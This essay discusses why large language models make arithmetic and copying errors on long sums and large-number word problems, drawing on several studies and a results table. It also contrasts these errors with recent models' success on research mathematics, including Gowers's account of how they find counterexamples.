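Someone who only wants correct sums has little reason to forbid a calculator. A short Python script adds thousand-digit numbers instantly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect in Bie and colleagues' tests when it could run code.

A tool doesn't help if the model gives it the wrong numbers, though. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that some models miscopied large numbers from a question, for example writing 13,337,042 for 1,337,042. Qwen 2.5 7B did this in 4 of 100 answers when the numbers were in the millions. A useful test of tool use would therefore report separately how often a model calls the tool, enters the right numbers and copies the result correctly.

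Bie and colleagues accept that tools or extra training could probably fix models' errors in addition. They study addition anyway as "a convenient probe" of weaknesses that nobody can fully anticipate, and they doubt that correcting such weaknesses one at a time will lead to reliable general systems. Meyerson and colleagues likewise use a puzzle that a few lines of code can solve, because they want to know how many steps a system can take without an error.

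I think this reply is partly right.

The test is still relevant to long tasks that a script can't do because each step requires reading. For example, a model that makes a mistake on one in 100 insurance claims will probably get several wrong when it checks 500 against the same written rule. But addition is useful for this purpose only if a model's mistakes on addition predict its mistakes on those tasks.

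There is little evidence on this. Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle longer problems than Claude Sonnet 4 on both long sums and Hou and colleagues' letter-shifting task, so the ranking was the same. But the lengths the models could handle differed so much between the two tasks that neither could have been predicted from the other.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) separates fundamental failures, which come from a model's basic design and affect many tasks, from limitations confined to one area. It counts limited working memory as fundamental. Losing track of position in a long string of digits looks like a failure of this kind, so it should appear in other tasks too. Trouble caused by three-digit tokens probably affects little besides numbers. A score for long sums combines both kinds of failure, so it is a rougher measure than it appears.

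### Larger numbers in word problems

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether large numbers also disrupt a model's reasoning. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems, and replaced the numbers, all of which had one or two digits. At the easiest of six levels, the new numbers had as many digits as the originals. At the hardest, they were between 1 million and 10 million, so 5 dance classes a day became 3,124,213. The researchers enlarged only one factor in each multiplication, to keep the answers manageable, and made 50 versions of every problem at each level.

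The solution method is the same whatever the numbers are, so the researchers separated reasoning errors from calculation and copying errors. When a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4o translated its written solution into a short program. If the program gave the right answer, the reasoning was sound and the error was in calculation or copying. The researchers checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

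This method also shows roughly what each model would have scored with a perfect calculator. These are percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Large numbers | Large numbers, calculation corrected | Small numbers, calculation corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 61.5 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.8 | 80.6 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 82.7 | 86.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.7 | 90.1 | 95.0 |
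| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 94.7 | 94.9 |

A calculator would have corrected most of Llama's wrong answers but not all of Gemma's, because Gemma also chose the wrong steps more often when the numbers were large. GPT-4o's reasoning barely changed as the numbers grew. The early OpenAI reasoning model o3-mini made between 4 and 6 reasoning errors per 100 problems at every level, and wrote about twice as much at the hardest level as at the easiest.

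The researchers suspect that large numbers are unfamiliar to the models, since about 95 per cent of the numbers in GSM8K are below 1,000. The small models seem to have known the right method but used it less reliably on harder problems. In a single attempt, Gemma 2 2B found the method for 74 of 100 problems at the easiest level and 59 at the hardest. Given 48 attempts at each problem, it found the method at least once for 92 of the easiest problems and 94 of the hardest.

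Models also did better on a calculation when the researchers asked it alone instead of within a word problem. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the researchers retested only calculations that the models had got wrong, and any change of wording would probably have corrected some of those. Retesting the calculations that the models had got right would show whether the change of wording also made some of them go wrong.

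A rough check of the published scores suggests that models with weaker arithmetic also tend to reason less well. Ranking the nine models other than o3-mini by their calculation errors on the largest numbers, and again by their reasoning errors on the smallest, gives a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. WizardMath 7B is one exception, with reasoning errors on only 8.1 per cent of the easiest versions but calculation errors on 42.5 per cent of the hardest. Nine mostly small models are also a small sample, and better training probably improves both abilities at once.

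Models can also reason poorly when their arithmetic is strong. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) reports that models did much worse on harder versions of the same school problems, although they could calculate accurately with most of the numbers involved. Gemma 2 9B, for example, could add and subtract numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. Difficulty with arithmetic is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

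### Research mathematics

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that a version of its next major model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Nobody had made progress on the main result of any of these problems for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

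One of the ten results is about colouring the lines between points. If lines join every pair of points in a set, and each line has one of $k$ colours, then a large enough set must contain a triangle of a single colour. With two colours, six points are enough. OpenAI's model proved that the number of points required grows faster than exponentially with $k$. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal, had once worked on the problem and had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

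Part of the contrast between models' success at research and their mistakes on sums comes from comparing different models under different conditions. The contrast seems odd because people learn arithmetic long before they do research. The models that failed on long sums in Bie and colleagues' tests dated from 2025 or earlier and were told to write only the answer, while OpenAI's newer model worked on its ten problems at length. GPT-6.1 Sol rarely made mistakes in Mohsenvand's tests when it had room to work.

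The contrast was already visible in 2025, however. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter, a mathematics professor, describes two models that solved five of the six problems in a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians, tying with 46 of the students. Vatter writes that the same models often stumble on basic logic, and sees "sharp peaks and valleys" in what models can do, quite unlike the abilities of students. A system can also do arithmetic reliably without being able to prove theorems, as a pocket calculator does.

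In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written in August, Gowers (2026) observed that the most famous results by language models had nearly all been examples or counterexamples, each of which settles a question by exhibiting one object with the right properties. He doubted that models have any special gift for such problems. He suggested that they succeed because they know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to make many unsuccessful attempts. These abilities help with several ways of looking for examples, such as trying every standard example in turn or picking one at random and showing that it probably works.

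Other methods depend on judging whether an approach is making progress, so that one can abandon most possibilities without exploring them. Gowers calls this judgment a "nose" and thought that models did not yet have it as much as people do. GPT-5.6 Pro often reported reducing his problem to a narrower one, but he found this less encouraging after it had happened five times without real progress. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models have few examples from which to learn this judgment. He presented his view of models as an impression from his own conversations and expected them to overcome the difficulty, probably soon. As a sign of this, he would look for a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, whose method was unlike anything he had thought of trying.

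The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticizes another outlet for summarizing Gowers's post as calling models strong calculators but poor creative thinkers. Gowers made no such sweeping claim. He wrote that models can prove difficult theorems, and his argument has little to do with calculation.

His account does help explain how a model could succeed at research and still get a sum wrong. A search for a proof can fail hundreds of times and still succeed, provided a person or a proof-checking program can recognise the attempt that works. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance, 500 independent attempts will include at least one success more than 99 per cent of the time. A test of long sums usually allows one attempt at each, so a model with a 1 per cent chance on each sum would get almost all of them wrong.

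Proofs still require accuracy, because one wrong step can ruin a long argument just as one wrong carry ruins a sum. A system that produces correct proofs must either make few mistakes or find and repair them. A model that has to answer immediately can't repair its mistakes, so its score on long sums is weak evidence of how well it could do research with time to check its work. The score is more relevant to someone who relies on a single answer from a model without checking it.
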